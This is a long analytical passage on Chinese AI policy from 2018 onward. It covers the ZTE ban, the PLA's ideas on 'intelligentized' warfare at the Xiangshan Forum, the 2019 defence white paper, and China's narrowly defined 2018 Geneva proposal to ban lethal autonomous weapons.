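ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment and smartphones, had admitted to violating American sanctions on Iran and North Korea and reached a settlement with the US government. In April 2018 the Commerce Department said that ZTE had broken the settlement and banned American companies from selling to it. ZTE depended on American components, so it had to stop operating. It survived because Xi spoke to Trump, who had the ban lifted.

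The ban had nothing to do with AI, and many people in China thought ZTE had been reckless, as DigiChina's *China’s Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI’s Core* (2018) acknowledged. But they were alarmed that a foreign government department could nearly destroy a large Chinese company by stopping the sale of parts. Any Chinese AI company that depended on American chips was exposed in the same way.

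Xi had been arguing for technological self-reliance for years. According to Brookings, he had called foreign control of core technology China's "biggest hidden danger" well before the trade war, and compared reliance on it to building a house on someone else's foundation. He returned to core technologies and self-reliance that April, in a speech on cybersecurity and on visits to high-tech facilities. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* describes him praising what China had achieved in industrial isolation during the Cold War. The ZTE case gave the danger he had warned about an example that every official knew.

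In the week of the Politburo session, Washington also restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, on national security grounds. Vu (2018), relaying a Washington Post report in *President Xi Jinping calls for self-reliance, reducing dependence on foreign countries*, quoted the analyst Yanmei Xie as saying that ZTE's near collapse had reinforced the leaders' desire for technological self-reliance. Much as in a security dilemma, each side could see its own steps as defensive. Washington could say it was punishing a sanctions violator and guarding its chip industry, while Beijing could say it was protecting its companies from further bans. But Beijing did so through state support for Chinese technology, which was one of Washington's complaints.

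### What Tan Tieniu told the legislators

Five days before Xi's speech, Tan Tieniu mentioned ZTE in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual meetings. The published version of Xi's speech does not mention the company. Tan was a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL* dates his lecture to 26 October. The committee's chairman, Li Zhanshu, was also a member of the Politburo, so the two audiences overlapped.

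Tan told the legislators that American companies led in AI chips, servers, operating systems, open-source algorithms, cloud services and self-driving cars, according to the translation DigiChina published as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan said the ban on ZTE had shown why China needed "independent, controllable" technologies of its own, and that China had to learn from its reliance on imported components, advanced chips and basic software "to avoid repeating this disaster".

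Tan backed this up with figures. China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in how often other researchers cited them, adjusted for field. The Academy counted 1,325 high-quality papers from the United States and 248 from China. No Chinese company was in the top ten of a market research firm's ranking of more than 100 AI chip makers. An Oxford report put China's overall AI capabilities at about half of America's. These measures come from different sources and some are rough, but Tan used them together to tell the legislators that China was strong in AI applications and weak in the underlying technology.

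In the lecture, Tan warned of a bubble, criticised local governments for swarming into AI, and said that machines with general intelligence were a long way off. But he also expected international competition to become fiercer, and introduced this point with Putin's line that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, without naming Putin. He ended by urging China to run at top speed to "win the Intelligence Era".

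Tan also supported cooperation, but with China as the supplier. He wanted China to avoid the "technological protectionism" of some other countries, build shared AI platforms, and export cheap, advanced products to Asia, Africa and South America. This would reduce China's dependence on the United States and increase other countries' dependence on China. Tan also cited Xi's letter to Shanghai, but he used the sentence about economic growth and city services and omitted the offer to share.

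Gregory Allen met Chinese officials on four trips in the second half of 2018. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he concluded that China's leaders wanted to keep their access to foreign technology in the short term while building independence for the long term. Access mattered a great deal because more than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors and none of the most popular machine learning frameworks came from China. On this reading, the letter served the first aim and the Politburo speech the second. This explains the timing and content of both, though it rests partly on private conversations that nobody else can check.

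China was also far from independent in chips. Baidu and Alibaba both announced plans in 2018 to design their own AI chips, but DigiChina noted that all of China's leading AI chip companies had signed up with TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, to make their designs.

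## The Xiangshan Forum of October 2018 and the military's view of AI

On 24 October 2018, a week before Xi addressed the Politburo, Major General Ding Xiangrong told a largely foreign audience at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing that China's armed forces would use new technology to catch up with the strongest militaries. Ding was deputy director of the General Office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The next day Zeng Yi, an arms company executive, told the forum that machines would one day do the fighting.

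China's Defence Ministry invites foreign officers, officials and scholars to the Beijing Xiangshan Forum every year, so the Chinese speakers knew that foreign governments were listening. Yang Tiehu (2018) reported more than 500 delegates from 67 countries in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*, published by Huanqiu, the Chinese website of the Global Times. That year the organisers put AI and the changing form of war on the agenda for the first time. NATO's deputy secretary general, Rose Gottemoeller, addressed a special session on AI, as Suresh reported in *NATO's Gottemoeller Discusses Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence in China*.

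### What Ding and Zeng told the delegates

Gregory Allen, who also spoke at the forum, recorded both speeches in his paper for CNAS. Ding said China's armed forces meant to "narrow the gap" with the world's advanced military powers, and that a military revolution in information technology and "intelligent technology" gave them the chance to do so. This aim was consistent with a wish to overtake others, as were the AIDP's admissions of weakness, though foreign delegates could take it as reassurance. Xi had given a more forceful order a year earlier, when he told the Communist Party's congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", as Kania notes in a paper for the Hoover Institution.

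Zeng was blunter than Ding. "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," he said. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, would be commonplace by 2025. He called the growing military use of AI "inevitable". He compared today's mechanised equipment to a hand and the AI of future wars to a brain, and thought that a "cluster" of AI systems might come to dominate command in place of people.

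Allen describes Zeng's employer in the main text only as China's third-largest defence company, but names it in an endnote as NORINCO. In *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*, Claudio Bertolotti, a member of the Italian delegation, listed Zeng as a vice-director general of the company. NORINCO, whose full name is China North Industries Group Corporation, is state-owned, and Zhao (2025), in *China's largest weapons manufacturer appoints new chairman*, called it the country's biggest developer of land armaments. Zeng was in a good position to know what Chinese factories were preparing to build, but he also had an interest in selling it, and he was not announcing government policy.

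The Zeng Yi who looked forward to wars without soldiers is a different person from the Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is one of China's best-known AI ethicists and whose name often appears in English as Yi Zeng. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists the professor's work on AI safety and governance and his advisory roles at the United Nations and UNESCO.

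Bertolotti gave a milder summary of the NORINCO speech, in which automatic systems take a leading part in training and combat but people do not disappear. He also reported Zeng as saying that "supremacy in the intelligence sector" would separate winners from losers, which sounds like a reference to spying. Allen's version was "intelligence supremacy". Chinese has separate words for machine intelligence and the intelligence that spies collect, but English uses the same word for both. Zeng probably meant superiority in machine intelligence, which PLA strategists call *zhizhiquan*.

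Other speakers at the session shared Zeng's confidence. A Bangladeshi speaker described a revolution that would be deadly for those who failed to adjust, a Pakistani professor called for urgent and permanent investment, and a Russian executive expected those who overlooked ethics to take the lead on the battlefield. An Indian general, Praveen Chandra Kharbanda, was more cautious and thought robots would support troops without entirely replacing them.

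The Chinese speakers were also open about uses of AI that foreigners might object to. General Wang Ning of the People's Armed Police boasted that big data and face recognition had helped to stop 1,200 "terror organizations" in Xinjiang while they were still planning attacks. CNAS discussed this claim alongside the persecution of the region's Uighurs, which AI surveillance had aided.

Yang Yi, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, took part in the same session as Zeng and gave Huanqiu an interview in Chinese. She warned that new technologies were in a phase of "wild growth" without international rules, though she proposed none in the published interview. She advised China to track how other major countries were using these technologies militarily and shaping the rules. She also wanted China to speed up development of its own disruptive technology and build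 "asymmetric" capabilities, which exploit an opponent's weak points instead of matching its strengths.

Other Chinese participants stressed the dangers more. Huang's *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable* reports that a retired Chinese major general warned at the 2019 forum that replacing soldiers with robots would save lives but make war easier to start. Some PLA scholars also favoured arms control.

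### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

PLA writers divide modern warfare into mechanized, "informatized" and "intelligentized" stages. A mechanized force depends on engines and guns. An informatized force connects its ships, aircraft and troops through sensors, satellites and computer networks. In intelligentized warfare, AI becomes as important to military power as information technology is to an informatized force. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reconstructed the thinking behind this idea from Chinese military articles, technical journals, official plans and patents.

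Networked sensors collect more data than a headquarters can process, so the PLA wants software to sort it and pick out what matters. A commander who understands the battlefield sooner can act sooner. PLA writers often use a cycle that the American colonel John Boyd described, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed, and AI could shorten every step.

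If both sides speed up in this way, people eventually become the slowest part of the system. Some PLA writers call that point a battlefield "singularity". Officers would then move from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", supervising the machines and keeping final authority. Some writers go further and expect machines to become the main fighters, with people as planners, administrators and commanders. Zeng's prediction belongs to this line of thought and also follows the logic of a security dilemma.

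AlphaGo's defeat of the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 made this future seem close and prompted high-level PLA seminars. One Chinese commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. That August, a commentary from the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department argued that AlphaGo had shown the enormous potential of AI in command and decision-making.

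The comparison with Go has limits. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself, whereas enemies in war hide and deceive. The PLA also had no recent combat experience, and Kania thought it might struggle to collect and share the data military software would need about Chinese and foreign forces.

Kania warned against assuming the PLA had a single view. In 2017 it had no formal AI strategy, and she found both "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" and reminders that AI is not all-powerful. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who had called military AI a rare strategic opportunity, expected the highest form of intelligence to combine people and machines. Zeng's prediction of a battlefield without people was therefore at one extreme of Chinese military opinion.

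The PLA's command habits could lead it to favour or resist autonomous systems. Its senior commanders tend to distrust subordinates and micromanage units several levels below them, so they might welcome machines that bypass junior officers. But the same distrust could make them reluctant to delegate decisions to software. The Communist Party, which controls the PLA, also has reasons for caution. In 2017 the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots on its service after they criticised the Party, and a weapon that escaped political control would worry Party leaders much more.

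### The military argument for leapfrogging

The PLA had fallen behind in the previous military revolution, when American forces mastered computer networks and precision weapons. According to Kania, its officers feared another "generational gap" with the United States, which they call the "powerful adversary" and measure their progress against. The PLA would always remain behind if it copied each American system in turn.

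AI seemed to offer a way out, because a new form of warfare would change what counts as military strength. Liu used a Chinese expression about overtaking another car on a bend, where the leading car's speed on the straight matters less. He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Xi used similar language when he urged the armed forces to turn sharply and surpass those ahead of them.

In the theory as CNAS set it out, American strength in older weapons becomes a handicap. The United States had spent heavily on stealth aircraft, aircraft carriers and precision munitions, and companies, politicians and parts of the armed forces had an interest in keeping these programmes going. A Chinese think tank scholar told Allen that Washington would probably spend too much on maintaining and upgrading mature systems and too little on the new ones that could make them obsolete. American critics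 had made similar complaints, and Allen cited a *Foreign Policy* article titled *America's Military Is Choking on Old Technology*.

For example, China would not need a carrier fleet equal to the American one if long-range autonomous submarines could threaten American carriers at much lower cost. Swarms of drones might do the same by attacking in numbers too large for a ship's defences to stop. This idea builds on the PLA's policy, dating from the 1990s, of developing "trump card" weapons against the weak points of American forces. AI gave the PLA new weapons of this kind to consider.

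The PLA too had old equipment and officers with reasons to protect it. Allen thought this mattered less in China, because military spending had tripled between 2007 and 2017 and officers generally accepted that many of their platforms had to be replaced anyway. Tripling in ten years is almost 12 per cent a year before inflation. After inflation, the rate would be close to Wallace's 10 per cent threshold for an arms race. But most of that growth came before AI was a military priority, so it is poor evidence of an AI arms race.

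The leapfrog argument depends on the United States being slow to change. Chinese officers also feared that the Americans were already moving quickly into AI, and if they were right, the case for an easy overtaking was weaker. The argument also assumes that a military can skip the skills of the previous stage. Kania pointed out that automated systems often need better-trained people, and the PLA was still struggling to recruit them.

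### How far the PLA was responding to the United States

American planners use the term "offset" for a technology that makes up for an opponent's advantages. The first was nuclear weapons, and the second combined stealth, precision strike and battle networks. In the mid-2010s, the Pentagon looked for a third in learning machines, closer teamwork between people and computers, and autonomous weapons that could withstand cyberattack. American leaders began this Third Offset Strategy because they worried about China's and Russia's growing capabilities, including weapons meant to keep American forces at a distance.

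PLA academics followed the strategy from the start, and Kania concluded in a Hoover Institution paper that the strategy had shaped the PLA's priorities and intensified its search for new capabilities. China had armed itself partly to counter American power. The Pentagon responded, the PLA reacted to that response, and Americans then cited Chinese military AI as a reason to do more.

PLA writers mostly adapted their ideas about combining people and machines from American writing, often without defining them clearly. They took over the distinction between people "in" and "on" the loop, which Kania also found in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. They also studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research project of the mid-2000s that was meant to help American officers decide faster than the enemy by predicting how a battle might develop and suggesting courses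 of action.

Chinese military interest in AI predates the Third Offset. A state research programme had funded early work related to AI since the late 1980s. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) reports that in 2011 the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The PLA also seemed more interested than the Pentagon in using AI for command and war-gaming, and its writers more openly discussed taking people out of decisions. The American strategy made military AI more urgent in China and supplied much of the vocabulary, but the PLA would probably have pursued military AI without it.

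### The research centres behind the speeches

In early 2018 the Defence Ministry set up two research organisations in Beijing, the Unmanned Systems Research Center under Yan Ye and the Artificial Intelligence Research Center under Dai Huadong. Each soon had more than 100 research staff, according to CNAS, which ranked them among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organisations in the world. Some private companies were larger, with about 600 full-time researchers at SenseTime and around 700 staff in all at Google's DeepMind.

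Both centres belong to the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Allen described the institute as a subsidiary of the National University of Defense Technology, though scientists there have written in their papers that it belongs to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research academy. The AI centre studied robotics, communication within swarms, wireless networks and cybersecurity, and probably did classified work. Allen could not estimate its budget from its staff numbers, because Chinese researchers with doctorates from Chinese universities earned much less than their Western counterparts.

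The PLA was also drawing on civilian researchers, as instructed in the AIDP. Kania's Hoover Institution paper describes a laboratory for military AI that Tsinghua University was building with the Central Military Commission's support. Baidu had set up a joint laboratory on command and control with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. The same company tested swarms of 67 and then 119 fixed-wing drones, followed by a swarm of 200 in May 2018.

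These tests were less conclusive than they looked because an observer cannot easily tell whether drones in a formation are making decisions or following a programmed route. Working with civilian firms was also harder than the plans implied. The PLA had usually preferred to buy from the state defence industry, and private companies had trouble meeting its standards and were not always eager to work with it. In February 2019, Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* described PLA concepts for "intelligent operations" as only beginning to take shape. The new centres are evidence that the PLA had committed people and money to military AI, but they do not establish that it had anything ready for use in war.

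### The defence white paper of July 2019

On 24 July 2019, China's State Council Information Office published a defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which set out the government's view of future war. A defence white paper explains Chinese policy to readers at home and to foreign governments, and it is a much better guide to the official position than an executive's speech.

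In the 2019 white paper, the government described war as evolving faster towards its informatized form and said that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". It listed AI among the technologies with military uses, along with quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things. The previous white paper, in 2015, had mentioned "intelligent" weapons alongside long-range, stealthy and unmanned ones, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. The 2019 text went further by describing a new form of war, and NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, singled out the sentence on intelligentized warfare as notable. English-speaking readers could easily miss it because the official translation uses "intelligent warfare", which does not sound like a term of military theory.

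The paper also warned that China faced "risks from technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". PLA officers had expressed the same fear in their articles for years, and Ding's promise to narrow the gap was based on it. CNAS's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) highlighted a call for the armed forces to adapt to a new landscape of "strategic competition", in a text that also criticised American "hegemonism". The Chinese government was thus openly telling foreigners that it saw military competition and intended to keep up.

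The white paper's denial of an arms race covers only nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019) quotes the sentence "China does not engage in any nuclear arms race with any other country" from a passage that largely repeats the 2015 edition. The government then promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires. The white paper also mentions growing signs of arms races in the world but does not connect them to AI, so an official could not have relied on it to deny that China was in an AI arms race.

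### What the PLA had carried out by 2026

In April 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully matched its own definition of an AI weapon, though it had come close in places. Chinese engineers had been working for years on missiles that recognise their targets, and the PLA had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy. The navy had used an underwater glider in exercises in the South China Sea. Much of this added autonomy to existing types of weapon, and was less dramatic than the leap Liu and Zeng had described.

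Later evidence shows continued effort but does not reliably measure success. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to an American commission, described China's military uses of AI as still "shrouded in secrecy". In January 2025, the PLA's official newspaper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking). The newspaper's editors check that articles agree with military and Party positions, so the subject was clearly acceptable, but an article about future war is not evidence of new equipment.

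The PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Two weeks later, delegates at the Xiangshan Forum again discussed technology and the evolution of warfare. A Pakistani delegate, Ahmed Saeed, praised the parade and said that innovation could not be stopped but could be made safe, as Li (2025) reported in *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*. The parade showed that the PLA had invested in a wide range of uncrewed weapons, but not how much they did without a human operator or how they would perform against an enemy that jammed their signals.

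Corruption may have slowed the work. In February 2026 China's legislature expelled three senior figures from the defence and nuclear industries, two of them leading scientists, according to Caixin's *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature* (2026). One was a former chairman of the state-owned aviation company. The report does not link any of the three to AI. An anti-corruption campaign on this scale can delay projects and make managers afraid to take risks, though it could also remove people who were wasting money.

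Zeng's date for autonomous weapons, 2025, has passed. By then both armies in Ukraine were using drones in enormous numbers, but soldiers were still fighting and dying there. Whether lethal autonomous weapons had become commonplace depends on the definition. Some air defence systems could select and engage targets by themselves long before Zeng spoke, but by the much narrower definition that China gave the United Nations in April 2018, there was no sign that any military even wanted such a weapon.

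## China's 2018 proposal to ban autonomous weapons

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats in Geneva called for a treaty to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. None of the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council supported such a treaty. That same week, however, the Chinese delegation defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost no weapons that any army wanted to build. Six months later, Zeng Yi told the Xiangshan Forum that lethal autonomous weapons would soon be commonplace.

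### The talks in Geneva

The diplomats were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts the use of weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members cover each type of weapon in a separate protocol, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a new protocol. They had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on what the term meant. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018) records 84 countries at the April session. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a complete ban.

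Early in the week, the Chinese delegation explained what it thought should count as a lethal autonomous weapon, first in the debate and then in a position paper dated 11 April. That Friday, it announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

China called for a ban in the speech, not in the paper, although Allen later attributed the call to the paper. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the April 2018 paper with one China had submitted in December 2016. In 2016 China had supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers, but in the April paper it asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms applied to them. Two days later, its diplomats again supported a protocol. Kania saw strategic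 ambiguity in these shifts, though the delegation may have saved its proposal for Friday, when the agenda turned to the way ahead.

### The five conditions

According to the position paper, as Kania quotes it, a lethal autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

- lethality, meaning that it carries a large enough payload to kill;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
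- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop it once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The explanation of lethality comes from *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post that quotes a journal article. Pytlak (2018) reported in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, a newsletter report on the first two days of debate, that China wanted any definition to include all five characteristics. A weapon that lacked one would therefore fall outside the ban.

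The last three conditions exclude most real weapons. Commanders want to be able to call off an attack, and Kania wrote in 2020 that no military appeared interested in a weapon that nobody could stop. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target already violates the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians. A weapon that kept learning in battle would endanger its owner, because an enemy could manipulate what the weapon learned.

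### Three weapons under the definition

The effect is easier to see with particular weapons.

| Condition | Armed drone whose operator can abort the attack | Loitering munition that picks its own target in a set area | Machine that nobody can stop once launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes, if armed to kill |
| Autonomy | No | Arguably, after launch | Probably |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Depends on the model | Yes |
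| Indiscriminate effect | No | No, if it looks for particular targets | Not necessarily |
| Evolution | No | Not with fixed software | Not necessarily |
| Covered by the ban? | No | No | Only if it meets all the other conditions |

China's proposed ban would not cover a drone whose operator can abort the attack, because the operator has some control over it. This would be true even if the drone's software could find the target, follow it and aim without help.

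A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. If its crew choose the area and tell it to look for radar stations, and it then selects and attacks one without asking anybody, it is close to what many people mean by a "killer robot". Under the US Defense Department's directive, it would count as an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would not count under China's definition, even if the crew had no way to call it back, because it attacks radars rather than everything it meets and does not teach itself new abilities.

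The proposed ban would not cover a machine just because nobody could stop it. The machine would also have to kill indiscriminately and develop in ways its makers had not expected. A landmine is lethal, works without an operator, cannot tell a soldier from a child, and usually cannot be switched off from a distance, but the ban would not cover it because it does not learn.

The loitering munition fits the PLA dictionary's definition of an "AI weapon", which includes the ability to distinguish enemy targets. That definition is almost incompatible with the position paper's, which describes a weapon that kills regardless of target, so China's diplomats were proposing to ban something quite different from what its officers were writing about.

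### Use, development and production

Activists in Geneva asked the Chinese delegation how far its proposal went. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported the same day that China had confirmed its call for a ban was "limited to use only". Wareham later explained that China did not want to ban development or production. The proposal referred only to use, but the explicit exemption for development and production comes from the delegation's answer to the activists.

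China's written papers are consistent with that answer. Its 2016 proposal also concerned use. In the 2018 paper, China urged countries not to use the weapons indiscriminately against civilians, but opposed any "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede AI development.

Banning the use of a weapon but not its development had a precedent in the CCW. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China had taken as its model in 2016, prohibits using or transferring the weapons but not developing them. Such a ban has some value, since armies are less likely to plan and train around a weapon they are forbidden to use. It does much less to relieve a security dilemma, because if China could lawfully build and store these weapons, its neighbours would have to prepare for a war in which China used them.

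On the day of the proposal, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania thought this showed that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own autonomous weapons. The competition was consistent with the proposal, which would have banned the use of autonomous weapons but not research on them, and whose definition of such weapons excluded swarms that their operators could stop.

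### Allen's criticism

Gregory Allen was willing to believe that some Chinese officials feared an arms race. In his paper for CNAS, he noted that governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. But he considered China's position at the UN the strongest sign that it might be insincere. He called China's definition of autonomous weapons "bizarrely narrow" and thought it made a ban unnecessary and useless. In his view, the manoeuvre won China favourable coverage for supporting global restrictions while protecting it from charges of hypocrisy over its own military AI.

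The three test cases support Allen on the definition, and there is some evidence for his point about publicity. The campaign "warmly" welcomed China onto its list of countries that wanted a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. But in the same statement it disclosed one of the proposal's two large gaps, that the ban would cover only the use of the weapons, and it later marked China's name on the list with an asterisk.

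China's intent is harder to establish. Kania suggested that Beijing might want to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion about such weapons matters more. This would fit the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", using law to constrain and discredit an opponent while avoiding constraint oneself. Less cynically, Kania also suggested that PLA commanders, who tend to distrust even their subordinates, would probably not want to use a weapon that nobody could stop. The government may therefore have been sincere in opposing such weapons, since it lost nothing by giving them up.

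There was little sign that Chinese scientists were pressing for anything stronger. Allen cited a count by Jeffrey Ding, who found that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter for a ban worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Allen acknowledged that the evidence on this point was limited. Signing a foreign petition about weapons could also be riskier for a scientist in China than for one in the United States.

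### Armed drones for export

Allen also looked at Ziyan, a Chinese drone manufacturer that had sold its 38-kilogram Blowfish A2 to the United Arab Emirates and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. The company offered the drone with missiles or machine guns. On its website, Ziyan advertised that the drone carried out complex combat missions autonomously, including "targeted precision strikes".

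In October 2019 the Chinese delegation told a UN General Assembly debate that a binding agreement was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". A month later the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones in the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy. Esper did not name a model, but Kania thought he probably meant Ziyan's drones. She thought China's diplomatic statements contradicted its apparent intentions.

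An advertisement is weak evidence of what a weapon can do, because manufacturers exaggerate. Most of China's exported drones were flown by remote control. They sold well because they were cheaper than American ones and Chinese companies would sell to armed forces that American companies could not or would not supply. One state-owned company had opened factories for its CH-4 drone in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia.

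The exports broke no promise, since there was no treaty and China's definition would not have covered these drones. But they are evidence that China wanted to protect its large and growing export business in armed drones, which its definition left alone. A government seriously worried about machines killing on their own could have started by restricting sales of drones whose makers boasted of autonomous strikes.

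### The case for settling definitions first

China's diplomats faced complaints that they were spending too much effort on definitions. In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), which is included in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, China treated agreement on the definition and scope of autonomous weapons as a precondition for discussing anything else about them. A Chinese delegate made the same point in November 2017, saying that some of those present were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys.

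The delegate was right that there was confusion about what counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. In the April debate, France and Britain said such weapons did not yet exist, while the International Committee of the Red Cross thought some existing weapons had autonomy. Egypt said the term could cover anything from machines with something like free will to drones under full human control. In a summary published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2018), the chair identified four approaches to describing the weapons.

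Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) later developed the argument in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper led by researchers at Tsinghua University. Campaigners against landmines, cluster bombs and blinding lasers could point to a particular object, they wrote, but without an accepted definition of autonomous weapons, nobody can tell governments clearly which technologies to stop developing. They argued that a hasty general ban would hold back civilian AI. They also observed that a state could publish principles and promise restraint to reduce moral criticism from abroad. They were writing about states in general, but Allen suspected China of much the same behaviour.

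The need for a definition does not explain why China chose this one, since other states proposed simpler ones. Estonia wanted to cover weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, wanted to include any system that could kill without human input. Switzerland argued that states should not exclude a weapon from the definition merely because it had an off switch. Belgium's position was closer to China's, since it too was concerned about total autonomy, stop buttons and unpredictable machines, but it did not make indiscriminate effect part of the test.

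A better defence is that a narrow ban might have been a realistic first step. The major powers would never have agreed that spring to give up loitering munitions, but they might have agreed never to use a machine that nobody could stop. Once a protocol existed, its members could have extended it. However, the requirement that a weapon meet all five conditions weakens this defence. A ban on unstoppable weapons alone would have been modest but meaningful, and China could have proposed one by leaving out the conditions on indiscriminate effect and evolution.

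### The American and Russian positions

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel all rejected negotiations on new law. The United States saw no need for a working definition until states had agreed on what they wanted to achieve. Its paper for the previous session, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), had similarly proposed identifying general characteristics instead of negotiating a definition. In April the Americans warned against deciding in the abstract which machines were good or bad. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a US paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology.

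Russia wanted a definition, but only one that excluded every existing weapon, however automated. Pytlak recorded that the Russians objected to defining the weapons by their ability to select and attack targets, because they feared this would signal that only humans may perform those tasks. They maintained that even highly autonomous systems were always under human control.

The three governments had similar practical aims, since each wanted to remain free to develop the autonomous weapons it considered useful. The United States had a broad definition of such weapons in its own military rules but opposed a treaty, Russia wanted a narrow definition and also opposed a treaty, and China wanted a narrow definition but supported a treaty. China also conceded that existing law might not be enough, which the other two refused to do. Under the consensus rule, American or Russian opposition was enough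 to prevent a protocol, so China could support one without much risk of having to negotiate its wording.

### China's position since then

In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. This was an improvement, because a loitering munition that escaped the ban would at least face some regulation. In the Chinese paper published by UNODA (2022), the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons included, but were "not limited to", the familiar list beginning with lethality and autonomy. The phrase "not limited to" could let states prohibit other kinds of weapon, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, a longer list would make the ban even narrower.

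China has continued to support a ban while keeping its own options open. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) found that China repeatedly endorsed a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons. In November 2023 China abstained when a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported and Russia opposed. In a November 2025 paper for the CCW's members, China (2025) called its approach to military AI "responsible and constructive" and said that such systems should comply with international humanitarian law and minimise collateral casualties. Those principles apply to military AI in general and do not specify which weapons China would give up. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) examined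 official, military and academic writing inside China and found serious attention to ethics, but with human control placed under the Party's leadership. It also found a strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. Kania had described the Geneva proposal in similar terms eight years earlier.

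## State media replies to American alarm and American measures, 2018–2019

While Chinese diplomats in Geneva argued about one class of weapons, most replies to the broader claim that China and the United States were racing each other in AI came from journalists. They responded in March 2018, after Eurasia Group warned of a tech cold war; in February 2019, after Trump's executive order on AI; and in autumn 2019, when Washington sanctioned Chinese AI companies and two American advisory bodies published documents on AI and defence. In the first of these replies, Xinhua cited iFlytek and SenseTime as reasons not to fear Chinese AI, though both companies were on the American sanctions list by October 2019.

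### "More than one winner"

Xinhua filed its commentary of 2 March 2018 from Washington and published it in English, so Americans were the obvious audience. The writer complained of "cry-wolf alarms" that likened China's progress in AI to the launch of Sputnik, but did not play down that progress. The writer cited the venture capital research firm CB Insights, which reported that Chinese start-ups had taken 48 per cent of global investment in AI start-ups in 2017, overtaking American ones for the first time.

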